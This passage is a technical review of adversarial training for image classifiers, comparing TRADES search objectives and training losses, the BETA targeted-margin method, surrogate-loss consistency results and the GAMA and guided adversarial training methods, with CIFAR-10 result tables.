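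Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, question whether the penalty should aim for identical outputs. Robustness requires the predicted label to stay the same across the ball, but the internal representation can change with the input. They think it should change in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the label stays the same. To compute their penalty, they perturb two augmented copies of an image and mix the results. The penalty trains the model to make its prediction on this mixture match the same mixture of the two clean predictions.

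The motivating experiment used plain PGD training on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues selected the correctly classified images that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual ε, and reduced or removed the perturbations on only those images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, while clean accuracy varied with the size of the perturbation. Weakening the perturbations on the other images seriously damaged robustness. If the same holds for TRADES, which they did not test in this experiment, requiring full agreement on images very close to a decision boundary lowers clean accuracy and adds very little robustness.

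## A controlled comparison of search objectives on CIFAR-10

TRADES differs from plain adversarial training in both its search and its training loss, so if a TRADES model is more robust, either change could be the reason. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) separated the effects of search and loss by pairing each of three search objectives with each of two training losses. This comparison is part of a DeepMind study of more than 150 robust models.

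### The design

The three search objectives are CE, KL and the margin. The training losses are CE on the altered input, as in plain adversarial training, and the TRADES loss. Two of the six pairings are the standard methods, and the other four are mixtures. Plain training with a KL search minimizes

CE(f(x + η̂), y), where η̂ maximizes KL(f(x + η), f(x)) over the ball.

TRADES with a CE search minimizes

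CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x + η̂), f(x)), where η̂ maximizes CE(f(x + η), y) over the ball.

A margin search chooses η̂ to maximize the margin instead, and either training loss can be used afterward. The weight update always treats η̂ as a constant. Gowal and colleagues put the altered prediction first in the KL, the reverse of the order used for TRADES above. For small perturbations the order makes no difference, because both versions have the same quadratic approximation.

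Everything else is the same across the six settings. The network is a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million weights, and the search takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255 in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. During training, Gowal and colleagues attacked 1,024 held-out images with 40-step PGD and kept the weights that did best, a form of early stopping. They trained two models per setting and used the same held-out images to choose between them.

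The chosen model was then tested on the full test set with a much stronger suite of attacks: Auto-PGD on CE, Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin, and MultiTargeted, which maximises the margin towards each wrong class separately. The two Auto-PGD attacks run for 100 steps from five starting points, and MultiTargeted runs for 200 steps from ten. The suite has no gradient-free attack, but its results agree closely with AutoAttack's. The early-stopped model by Leslie Rice and colleagues scores 53.38% under the suite and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

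Gowal and colleagues ran the whole grid twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. These images had no labels, so an ordinary classifier labeled them.

### The results

Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy under the strong suite, in per cent.

| Training loss | Search objective | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
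|---|---|---|---|
| CE (plain) | CE | 84.85 / 50.80 | 90.93 / 58.41 |
| CE (plain) | KL | 88.21 / 48.53 | 91.86 / 56.89 |
| CE (plain) | Margin | 85.12 / 48.79 | 90.01 / 55.18 |
| TRADES | CE | 83.01 / 52.76 | 89.12 / 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 / 51.91 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 / 51.28 | 86.88 / 57.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the standard form of TRADES has 1.11 points higher robust accuracy than plain training. This gain comes from the training loss, not the search. Changing only the training loss and keeping the CE search raises robust accuracy by 1.96 points, and changing the search to KL as well lowers it by 0.85 points. TRADES also has 2.11 points lower clean accuracy than plain training, and the training loss accounts for 1.84 of those points.

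The extra images change the ranking of the searches. With the TRADES loss, the KL search is now 0.47 points more robust than the CE search, so the training loss and the search each contribute about half of the gain over plain training. With the plain loss, the KL search rises from last place to fifth and the margin search falls to last, but the CE search is the most robust with or without the extra images.

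### What a KL search does under a CE training loss

Plain training with a KL search has the highest clean accuracy in the grid in both settings. On CIFAR-10 alone, it gains 3.36 points of clean accuracy over the CE search and loses 2.27 points of robust accuracy. With the extra images, it gains 0.93 and loses 1.52.

A likely reason is that the KL search returns easier training examples, with lower values of the loss that the weight update minimizes. In the three-class example, CE is about 0.82 at the point of highest KL and 0.97 at the point of highest CE. When the model already misclassifies an input, the KL search may return a point that the model classifies correctly.

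If this is correct, a KL search should have much the same effect as a weaker CE search. Gowal and colleagues tested weaker CE searches in a separate experiment on the number of steps. With four steps instead of ten, the CE search gave 87.98% clean and 47.91% robust accuracy, close to the 88.21% and 48.53% of the ten-step KL search. With the extra images, the four-step search had almost the same clean accuracy as the KL search (91.80%) but was 1.40 points less robust. The KL search is therefore somewhat better than a shortened CE search, but it takes more steps.

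The KL search does much less harm under the TRADES loss, where it lowers robust accuracy by 0.85 points without the extra images and raises it by 0.47 points with them. TRADES trains the model to reduce the same divergence that this search increases, so an input with high KL divergence is a hard example for that loss.

### Masking after a margin search

Under the strong suite, the margin search gives lower robust accuracy than the CE search with both training losses and in both data settings, even though the margin should in theory be the best of the three objectives. The point that maximizes the margin fools the classifier whenever any point in the ball does, and Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found in 2018 that attacks on the margin converge faster.

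Gowal and colleagues also attacked every model with 40-step PGD on the margin, a weaker test that would have hidden this result. The table gives each model's accuracy under that attack, then how many points lower its accuracy is under the strong suite.

| Training loss | Search objective | CIFAR-10 only: accuracy (loss) | With extra images: accuracy (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE (plain) | CE | 53.87 (3.07) | 61.46 (3.05) |
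| CE (plain) | KL | 50.67 (2.14) | 59.49 (2.60) |
| CE (plain) | Margin | 54.72 (5.93) | 61.53 (6.35) |
| TRADES | CE | 54.19 (1.43) | 61.25 (2.27) |
| TRADES | KL | 53.85 (1.94) | 61.11 (1.66) |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47 (3.19) | 61.37 (3.55) |

Plain training with a margin search ranks first of the six under the weak attack in both settings. Under the strong suite, it ranks fifth on CIFAR-10 alone and last with the extra images. Gowal and colleagues interpret the large drops in accuracy as gradient masking and note that the TRADES loss reduces this masking.

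The weak attack maximizes the same quantity as the search used to train these models, so the models may have learned to resist that search without becoming much harder to fool. The margin also makes this easier because its gradient depends on only two scores at a time, those of the true class and its strongest rival, so a search that starts towards one rival may never explore the others. MultiTargeted tries every rival in turn. Gowal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

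Early stopping may have made the masking worse, because it selected weights by their accuracy under 40-step PGD, and a masked model can score well on that test. Gowal and colleagues recommend using stronger attacks on the images used to decide when to stop. With a stronger attack there, the margin search might have trailed by less.

The theoretical result about the margin still holds, but only for the exact maximum over the ball, and training can make that maximum harder to find with ten steps of PGD.

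### Which differences are larger than chance

Gowal and colleagues trained the plain CE model ten times to measure how much results vary between runs. On CIFAR-10 alone, its robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% and its clean accuracy 84.85 ± 1.20%. With the extra images, both spreads were 0.25 points. If these are standard deviations, the robust accuracies of two models trained with the same settings would typically differ by about a third of a point.

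Plain training loses between 1.5 and 3.2 points of robustness with a KL or margin search, which is far outside this range. The 0.85-point advantage of the CE search under TRADES is about two and a half times the typical difference, so it is probably real too. The 0.47-point reversal with extra images is only 1.3 times that difference and could easily be due to chance. Only the plain model had ten runs, so all of this assumes that TRADES models vary as much as plain ones.

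Clean accuracy is harder to compare. In training on CIFAR-10 alone, it varies five times as much as robust accuracy, possibly because early stopping selects only for robustness. The KL search's 3.36-point gain under plain training is clearly larger than this variation, but the differences between the three TRADES models, at most 1.41 points, are not. Clean accuracy varies less with extra images, so those results are more useful. In them, the CE search under TRADES has 0.76 points more clean accuracy than the KL search and 2.24 points more than the margin search.

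### A larger ball has a similar effect

Gowal and colleagues also enlarged the ball by 10% or 20% during training without changing the search objective, and still tested at 8/255. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Method | Training radius | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CE search | 8/255 | 84.85 / 50.80 | 90.93 / 58.41 |
| Plain, CE search | 8.8/255 | 82.13 / 51.65 | 90.16 / 58.72 |
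| Plain, CE search | 9.6/255 | 83.60 / 51.81 | 89.39 / 58.77 |
| TRADES, KL search | 8/255 | 82.74 / 51.91 | 88.36 / 59.45 |
| TRADES, KL search | 8.8/255 | 82.93 / 52.80 | 86.86 / 59.21 |
| TRADES, KL search | 9.6/255 | 81.85 / 52.50 | 85.79 / 58.64 |

On CIFAR-10 alone, standard TRADES reaches 82.93% clean and 52.80% robust accuracy with a 10% larger ball. Replacing its KL search with a CE search at the original radius gives nearly the same result, 83.01% and 52.76%. With the extra images, the larger ball lowers both accuracies for TRADES.

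The 20% larger ball raises plain training's robust accuracy by about a point, nearly as much as switching to TRADES does, and lowers clean accuracy less. A paper that proposes a new search objective should therefore compare it with the old one at several radii. Otherwise, a one-point gain may come only from the new search making training slightly harder, which a larger ball can also do.

Other routine choices have effects of the same size. Increasing the batch from 128 to 512 images raised the plain model's robust accuracy by 0.88 points. Averaging the weights over training raised it by up to 1.51 points without reducing clean accuracy.

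### The grid replaces objectives and never adds them

Every search in the grid maximizes CE, KL or the margin alone, never a sum such as CE + λ · KL. TRADES with a CE search uses both CE and KL, but it uses CE to find the altered input and KL to train on it. The grid therefore compares single objectives and doesn't test whether a combined objective would do better than either of its parts. The three-class example gives some reason to expect a difference, since maximizing the sum there led to a successful attack that the CE search missed.

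The results are also six years old and come from one network on one dataset. Gowal and colleagues later combined TRADES with weight averaging, a smoother activation function and a much larger network, and reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without extra data and 65.88% with it, both records at the time. They used the original KL search in both cases, although the CE search had done better in their grid without extra data. Half a million extra images may already have affected whether CE or KL did better. Today's leading models train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, so the 2020 ranking may not apply to them.

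Later comparisons don't always separate the effects of the search and the training loss. Kozyra and Reinert added their smoothness penalty to plain PGD training, TRADES and MART, and each method kept its own way of constructing adversarial examples. This suited their aim of testing what the penalty adds to each method, but the differences between the methods again combine the effects of search and loss.

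### AI agents redesign the search

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) contains 140 tasks in which an AI agent tries to invent a better version of one component of a machine-learning system. In the task on ℓ∞ adversarial training, the agent can rewrite both the search and the training loss, while the networks, data, optimizer and final attacks stay fixed. It must improve robust accuracy and preserve clean accuracy with a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), two networks on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. The agents saw working code for the existing methods, including PGD training, TRADES and MART, and could test their ideas up to three times.

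OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed a combined objective of the kind missing from the 2020 grid. Its search maximizes

CE + λ · log(1 + exp(margin)), with λ = 1.

The second term is the CE if the true class and the most probable wrong class were the only two classes. It favors raising the probability of one wrong class over spreading probability across all of them. In the three-class example, the objective with this term is highest near (0.46, 0.66), where the model predicts class 3, so the attack succeeds. It would succeed for any λ above about 0.14, whereas CE + λ · KL needs a λ of about 0.57.

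GPT-5.4 also changed the training loss to give more weight to inputs on which the model is unsure. According to the experts who assessed the submissions, the weight is 0.35 plus 0.65 times the larger of two numbers: the total probability the model gives to the wrong classes, and the strongest rival's probability divided by the sum of that probability and the true class's. The second number never exceeds the first, so the margin doesn't affect this weight. It does affect the search and a separate term in the training loss.

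Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus kept the KL search from TRADES and changed only the training loss. It added CE on the altered input, then multiplied this CE and the KL penalty by one minus the probability of the true class at that input. Its method ranked last among the five agents' methods on MNIST but first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The experts credit the weighting for the CIFAR results. But the agents' methods differ in several respects, so the ranking doesn't show that the weighting caused those results, or that a KL search is better than GPT-5.4's combined one.

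The published scores are averages over eight tasks on trustworthy learning, which also cover attacks, privacy and the removal of training data. On each metric, the worst existing method scores 0 and the best scores 50. GPT-5.4 averaged 39.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 31.2, while the best existing methods averaged 45.6. None of the five agents matched that average, though newer versions of most of the models have since appeared. These averages don't show how well GPT-5.4's combined search worked. Because the search includes a margin term, its robust accuracy would also need checking with a strong attack suite, given the masking that Gowal and colleagues found.

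## Searching for the largest margin: the BETA method

In the DeepMind grid, models from plain training with a single search on the margin lost about six points of accuracy when a stronger attack replaced a weak one. BETA, short for Best Targeted Attack, also searches on the margin but runs a separate search for each wrong class. Robey and colleagues derived it from an argument that the attacker and the defender should pursue different objectives.

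### Why the two players might need different objectives

Plain adversarial training is a zero-sum game, because the attacker raises the same CE that the defender lowers. Robey and colleagues replace it with a problem on two levels:

minimize over θ the average of CE(f(x + η\*), y),
where η\* maximizes the margin at x + η over the ball.

The game is no longer zero-sum, because a perturbation with a higher margin can have a lower CE, as in the three-class example.

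They are right that the highest point of an upper bound need not be an error, but this doesn't show that CE in particular fails. Their recommendation that the attacker maximize a lower bound isn't sufficient either, because a function that equals zero everywhere is a lower bound on the error and gives the search no direction. The attacker needs an objective whose highest point in the ball is an error whenever the ball contains one, and the margin has this property.

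With two classes, CE also has the property, because CE = log(1 + exp(margin)) rises whenever the margin rises, so both are highest at the same points. The argument therefore applies only when there are at least three classes.

With K classes, CE is the logarithm of 1 plus a sum of K − 1 terms, one for each wrong class, and the largest term is exp(margin). Hence

log(1 + exp(margin)) ≤ CE ≤ log(1 + (K − 1) · exp(margin)).

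The margin at the point of highest CE is therefore at most log(K − 1) below the highest margin in the ball. If the attacker can push some wrong class ahead of the true one by more than log(K − 1), an exact search on CE will also find an error. The search can fail only when the highest margin is positive but no larger than this threshold, which grows with the number of classes, from 0.69 for three to 2.20 for ten, 4.60 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand. In the three-class example the highest margin was only 0.131, which is why CE could miss the error.

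In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) also separate the two objectives, but only for two classes. Their attacker maximizes a reflected CE, −log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is a lower bound on the error. It has the same highest points as CE but a very different slope. When the correct class leads by 5, the slope is 0.007 for CE and 0.993 for the reflected loss, so the search starts quickly on inputs where CE barely changes. This lets them prove that PGD comes close to the best attack on a two-layer network if a sufficiently strong attack exists, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the number of steps.

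Robey and colleagues cite Mianjy and Arora's work as showing improved robustness, but Mianjy and Arora report no significant effect on test performance. This is expected, because the two objectives have the same maximum. Signed gradient steps also don't depend on the size of the gradient unless it rounds to zero.

### One search per wrong class

For an input x of class y, where z_j is the score of class j, BETA training runs as follows.

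1. For each wrong class j, draw a random perturbation η_j from the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of z_j − z_y at x + η_j, and move η_j uphill with a standard optimizer such as RMSprop or Adam.
3. Project η_j back to the ball and to the range of valid pixel values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 T times for every wrong class.
5. Keep the perturbation that achieved the largest score difference.
6. Update the weights to lower CE at that point.

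The margin's gradient jumps whenever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. BETA avoids these jumps by running a separate search for each wrong class. Choosing the largest margin found across these searches gives the same answer as maximizing the margin directly, provided each search finds its own maximum.

The computation BETA requires grows with the number of classes. Ten-step PGD training needs about 11 forward and backward passes per input. With K classes and T steps, BETA needs (K − 1) · T + 1 passes. For ten steps, that is 91 passes with ten classes, 991 with a hundred and 9,991 with a thousand, or about 8, 90 and 900 times as many as PGD training. The searches are independent, so they can run in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

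Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), restates the method and adds a passage on how much computation it takes. BETA computes a perturbation for every class and discards all but one. Robey regards this extra computation as the trade-off for avoiding robust overfitting, described below, and for measuring robustness without special tricks.

### The smoothed variant

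A smoothed variant uses all the perturbations. Let M_j be the score difference that the search for class j achieved. The training loss becomes a weighted average of CE at all K − 1 points, where class j has weight

exp(μ · M_j) / sum over wrong classes k of exp(μ · M_k).

A large μ puts nearly all the weight on the best perturbation, which gives the original BETA, while a μ near zero makes every class count equally. In the three-class example, the searches for classes 2 and 3 reach mirror-image points with equal margins. BETA would keep one of them arbitrarily, but the smoothed version would train on both, with a weight of one half each. The weight update in the smoothed version needs K − 1 passes, so ten-step training on ten classes takes 99 passes instead of 91.

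Robey and colleagues justify the smoothing as a lower bound on the largest margin, but it is an upper bound. The smoothed quantity, (1/μ) · log Σ_j exp(μ · M_j), is never below the largest M_j and exceeds it by at most log(K − 1)/μ. The error matters little, since each perturbation still maximizes its own score difference and only the weights change. If all the classes had to share one perturbation and μ were 1, the smoothed quantity would equal log(exp(CE) − 1), which is highest exactly where CE is highest. Searching separately for each class keeps the smoothed variant from reducing to a search on CE. The published experiments cover only the original version.

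### Results on CIFAR-10

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. PGD training, TRADES and MART used ten search steps, and BETA used 5, 10 or 20 per class. They saved two sets of weights from each run, the best on held-out data and the last. They attacked each set with FGSM, PGD on CE with 10 and 40 steps, ten-step BETA and Auto-PGD. They did not run the full AutoAttack. The table gives the lowest accuracy across the five attacks, in per cent.

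| Training method | Clean, best weights | Robust, best weights | Clean, last weights | Robust, last weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71 | 43.64 | 83.21 | 39.45 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 43.34 | 81.42 | 40.97 |
| MART | 78.80 | 44.81 | 77.20 | 41.12 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 | 41.44 | 86.67 | 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 85.30 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 81.72 | 45.25 |

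With the best weights and ten steps each, BETA is 1.66 points higher than PGD training in clean accuracy and 0.68 points higher in robust accuracy. The clean difference could be chance, given how much clean accuracy varied between identical runs in the DeepMind study. With 20 steps, BETA is 1.63 points higher than PGD training in robust accuracy but 1.60 points lower in clean accuracy, and it uses about 16 times the computation. The five-step version is less robust than PGD training despite using four times the computation. PGD training was never run with a comparable amount of computation, so the table can't show whether using the extra computation for more steps of an ordinary search would have worked better.

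The comparison with TRADES is also doubtful. Waseda and colleagues trained a TRADES model on the same kind of network, with about the same clean accuracy, and it reached 48.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is five points above the TRADES result here, even though AutoAttack is the harder attack, and three points above the best BETA model.

### Robust overfitting

BETA's clearest advantage, shown in the last two columns, is that it largely avoids robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy peaks soon after the first learning-rate cut and then falls as training continues. Between the best and the last weights, PGD training loses 4.19 points of robust accuracy, MART 3.69 and TRADES 2.37. Ten-step BETA loses 0.20 points, and 20-step BETA loses almost nothing.

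Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from training against the wrong objective. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't rule out others. TRADES searches on KL and still overfits, so using CE in the search can't be the only cause. KL doesn't track the error either, though, so their explanation could still be right. BETA also differs from PGD training in running nine searches per input and keeping the strongest result. They did not include a control that ran nine searches on CE, which would have separated the effect of the objective from that of the extra searches.

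Early stopping already removes most of the damage with almost no extra work, so BETA's stability is useful mainly to someone who can't set aside held-out images or wants to train for a fixed time.

### Does BETA avoid gradient masking?

The closest match to DeepMind's masking test is a comparison of BETA's own ten-step attack with Auto-PGD. Accuracy is lower under Auto-PGD by 1.18 points for the model trained with 5 steps, 0.22 for the model trained with 10 and 1.64 for the model trained with 20. None of these differences suggests severe masking.

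A plausible reason is that BETA searches towards each rival class separately at every update, so a model gains little by learning to resist just one of those searches.

This test is much weaker than DeepMind's. Robey and colleagues did not attack these models with Square or with examples made on another network, the usual checks for masking. Their Auto-PGD runs may also have been weak. On the final weights from PGD training, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy only to 42.62%, while plain 40-step PGD reduced it to 39.45%, even though Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack. BETA probably masks less than a single margin search, but confirming this would take a stronger set of attacks.

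### Is cross-entropy safe for the defender?

BETA changes the attacker's objective but keeps CE as the defender's substitute for the error rate. Statisticians call a substitute loss consistent if, for any sequence of models whose average loss approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate also approaches its lowest possible value. For ordinary two-class classification, CE and most other convex losses (those whose graph never bends downward) are consistent.

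An adversary changes this. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) proves that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. Calibration is related to consistency but concerns one input at a time. In one example, the best linear classifier under a convex loss leaves 10.4% of inputs open to attack, while the best one under a calibrated loss leaves 1.2%. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) that no convex loss is consistent or calibrated in the adversarial setting. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) explains that calibration results don't carry over to consistency without stronger assumptions about the data.

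Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. Write the loss as φ(α), where α is positive when the classifier is right. The loss is consistent against an adversary for every data distribution if and only if some α satisfies

½ · φ(α) + ½ · φ(−α) < φ(0).

Where both classes are equally likely, committing to one of them must give a lower average loss than a score of zero. CE fails this test because its loss is 0.693 at a score of zero but averages 1.127 when committing with α = 2. A loss that is 1 for every wrong answer, falls linearly to 0 as α grows, and then stays at 0 passes, because it is 1 at a score of zero and averages one half for a firm commitment.

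In the standard counterexample, both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. One classifier gives every point a tiny positive score, except the centre, which gets a tiny negative one. As the scores shrink towards zero, its adversarial CE approaches the lowest possible value. But an attacker can always produce the wrong answer by moving the input to the centre or away from it, so the classifier's robust error is 100%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

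BETA doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker in the counterexample is already perfect. With two classes, exact searches on CE and on the margin find equally damaging points, so BETA and plain adversarial training minimize the same quantity and fail on the same data. Robey and colleagues leave the consistency of BETA to future work.

Such failures are probably rare. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that earlier work had found them only for this one atypical distribution. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, explains that CE is consistent if the data distribution is smooth enough and the best robust classifier is essentially unique. If some classifier has zero robust error, a model's robust error is at most its excess adversarial CE divided by log 2. For more than two classes, *Fundamental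 Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proposes smooth adversarial losses and proves bounds that link them to robust error within a chosen family of models.

Consistency describes what happens as the loss approaches its minimum. Training stops well short of that, so it also matters whether the model with the lower loss is the more robust one. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that a loss always ranks models correctly only if it is the 0-1 error, up to a positive factor and a constant for each class. Under CE or the margin, a model with almost 100% robust error can have a lower loss than one with none. Suppose one model is right on every input by 0.01. Another ties on 99 inputs in 100, which counts as an error, and is right on the last by 100. The second has the lower average margin, −1 against −0.01. The margin is therefore a poor way to compare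 models, though it is still a sound way to choose a perturbation for a given model.

The disagreement seems less common on real networks. Le and colleagues compared eight trained CIFAR-10 models with a ninth and highlighted one that had both higher robust accuracy and higher CE than the ninth. This held whether the 8/255 limit applied to each image's perturbation or only to the average over all images. They produced more extreme reversals by deliberately choosing single images.

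### Targeted attacks at the price of untargeted ones

BETA is a targeted attack, meaning each search aims at a chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack runs one search and accepts any error. Robey and colleagues ran BETA for 30 steps against nine leading CIFAR-10 models. Its estimates of robust accuracy were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times faster on average. But targeted Auto-PGD, with the same number of steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine models, so BETA's strength seems to come from trying many classes, which AutoAttack already does.

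In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured how much a single search misses and tried to close the gap without extra searches. Their attacks use the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. The simplest hybrid, Variant A, uses CE for the initial gradient of Auto-PGD and DLR for the rest of the search. Variant A+ adds a few early steps that push the input away from the class currently ranked tenth, then switches to the ordinary DLR search once the tenth-ranked class stops changing from step to step.

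The table gives robust accuracy for three WideResNet-28-10 models at ε = 8/255, where lower means a stronger attack. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, CE | 70.28 | 44.06 | 37.43 |
| Untargeted, DLR | 68.23 | 39.59 | 32.52 |
| Variant A | 67.67 | 39.00 | 31.44 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 38.94 | 31.40 |
| Targeted | 67.29 | 38.81 | 31.28 |

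The gap between CE and the targeted attack is 2.99 points with ten classes, 5.25 with a hundred and 6.15 with two hundred. It grows with the number of classes, as we would expect from the log(K − 1) bound. The number of classes isn't the only influence, since the gap is 4.25 points on SVHN, a set of house-number images that also has ten classes.

Variant A+ removes nearly all of the gap. It comes within 0.18 points of the targeted attack on 11 of the 12 combinations of model and norm, and within 0.70 points on the other, SVHN. On the CIFAR-10 model above, it takes 275 seconds, the same as the ordinary DLR search, while the targeted attack takes 1,938 seconds. The order of the losses matters, since starting with DLR and continuing with CE leaves accuracy at 69.55%, which is worse than using DLR throughout.

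Le and colleagues also found that MM, an existing attack on the margin, was nearly as effective as AutoAttack in much less time. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, MM reduced accuracy to 56.01% in two minutes, while AutoAttack took 104 minutes to reach 55.54%.

If one search can do nearly as well as nine, BETA might be able to avoid its main computational burden. But Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested their hybrids only as attacks on trained models, whose weights are fixed. During training, the weights can adapt to the search, and in the DeepMind grid a single margin search led to masking.

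## Adding a distance term to short searches: guided and nuclear-norm adversarial training

BETA strengthens the margin search by running it once for every wrong class. It takes less computation to run one search and improve its early direction with a term that grows as the prediction changes. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, used such a term to attack trained models, then added it to adversarial training with a one-step search.

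### A search that begins with disagreement and ends with the margin

Their attack is the guided adversarial margin attack, or GAMA. Let p be the model's probabilities on the clean input, q its probabilities on the altered one, and y the true class. GAMA maximizes

(max over wrong classes j of q_j) − q_y + λ · Σ_k (q_k − p_k)².

The first two terms are the margin in probabilities instead of scores. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the margin has the same sign either way. The last term is a disagreement term, the squared ℓ2 distance between the two predictions.

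GAMA's weight on the distance term, λ, starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 search steps, so the last 75 steps use the margin alone. The distance term can influence where the search goes, but not which point counts as best at the end.

The gradient of the distance term is

2λ · Σ_k (q_k − p_k) · ∇q_k.

The distance term weights each class's gradient in proportion to how far that class's probability has already moved, so the search pushes a wrong class that has gained probability up further and a class that has lost probability down further. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum, in which an optimizer keeps part of its earlier steps so that one misleading gradient can't reverse its direction. The comparison is loose, because momentum stores past steps while the distance term depends only on the current prediction. But the effect is similar, since the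 search tends to stay with the class already gaining.

The margin's gradient is ∇q_j − ∇q_y, which gives the strongest rival class a weight of 1 and the true class a weight of −1. When λ is 50, the distance term gives a class a weight of 1 once its probability has changed by 0.01. Early in the search, GAMA therefore mostly increases the difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed inputs.

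The gradient of the squared distance is zero at the clean input, as it is for KL. For small perturbations, the squared distance is about ηᵀGη, where G is the sum over classes of (∇q_k)(∇q_k)ᵀ. The Fisher matrix F is the same sum with each term divided by p_k. KL therefore gives extra weight to classes to which the model assigned low probability, while the squared distance gives a change of 0.01 the same weight in every class. GAMA starts at a random corner of the ball, with +ε or −ε added to each pixel value, so the distance term usually has an effect from the first step.

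The three-class example shows how this can help a one-step search. Suppose noise has moved the input (0, −1) by (0.1, 0), which raises the probability of class 3 by about 0.02 and lowers the probability of class 2 by the same amount. The CE gradient there is (0.042, 0.425), which points almost straight up. A step of length 0.8 along it, scaled back to the ball, gives a perturbation near (0.18, 0.78), and the model still predicts class 1. The gradient of the distance is (0.018, 0.002), which points towards class 3. If we maximize CE plus 10 times the distance, a step of the same length gives a perturbation near (0.43, 0.67), and the model predicts class 3.

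Like KL, the distance term can mislead the search. Suppose the noise moves the input by (0, −0.1) instead, which makes the model more confident in the right answer. The distance term then pushes the input further in that direction, and it outweighs CE once λ exceeds about 23.

### How much the distance term adds to an attack

Sriramanan and colleagues added GAMA's components one at a time and tested each version on the TRADES WideResNet-34-10. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent after one run of each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

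| Attack | 100 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CE | 55.61 | 56.70 |
| PGD on the margin in scores | 54.19 | 55.04 |
| PGD on the margin in probabilities | 53.94 | 54.87 |
| PGD on the margin in probabilities plus distance | 53.73 | 54.96 |
| Full GAMA | 53.29 | 54.95 |
| Full GAMA with Frank–Wolfe steps | 53.38 | 54.27 |

Most of the improvement over CE comes from the margin. With 100 steps, the distance term lowers accuracy by a further 0.21 points, and the rest of GAMA, including the random corner start, lowers it by 0.44. With ten steps, where λ stays constant, the distance term doesn't help.

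The ten-step improvement comes from the Frank–Wolfe method, an old optimization technique that replaces the signed step and projection with

η ← (1 − γ) · η + γ · ε · sign(∇L).

The new perturbation is a weighted average of the old one and the corner of the ball that the gradient points to, so it stays within the ball. With γ = 0.5, the starting value in the 100-step version, each step covers half the remaining distance to that corner, which suits an attack with few steps.

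Lowering λ to zero early in the search matters more than including the distance term at all. Against a ResNet-18 trained with the paper's own method, GAMA left 48.40% accuracy without the term and 47.76% when λ fell from 50 to zero over 25 steps. The attack was weaker than with no distance term when λ took all 100 steps to reach zero (50.64%) or stayed at 40 throughout (51.74%).

GAMA is a strong attack for the amount of computation it uses. One run reduces the TRADES model to 53.29% accuracy, close to the 53.18% that Sriramanan and colleagues measured with the full AutoAttack. It was stronger than single runs of Auto-PGD and FAB on all ten CIFAR-10 models they tried, and FAB took about six times as long. But GAMA still depends on gradients. On MNIST, one model trained with a one-step search kept 87.27% accuracy under GAMA but only 79.02% under AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free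 Square attack.

### Guided adversarial training

Guided adversarial training (GAT) puts the distance term into both the search and the training loss. On CIFAR-10, each update runs as follows.

1. Add +ε/2 or −ε/2 at random to each pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of CE + λ · distance at that point, and take one signed step of size ε.
3. Clip the result to the ball and to the range of valid pixel values.
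4. Update the weights to lower CE on the clean image plus λ times the distance between the clean and altered predictions.

In every second iteration, the search sets λ to zero, which leaves only CE, while the training loss keeps its distance term. Sriramanan and colleagues do this to make the perturbations more varied. It may also limit the harm from a distance term that pushes the search in the wrong direction, since a one-step search has no later steps in which to lower λ. For a ResNet-18, λ is 10 for most of training and 40 from epoch 85 of 100, when the learning rate drops for the second time.

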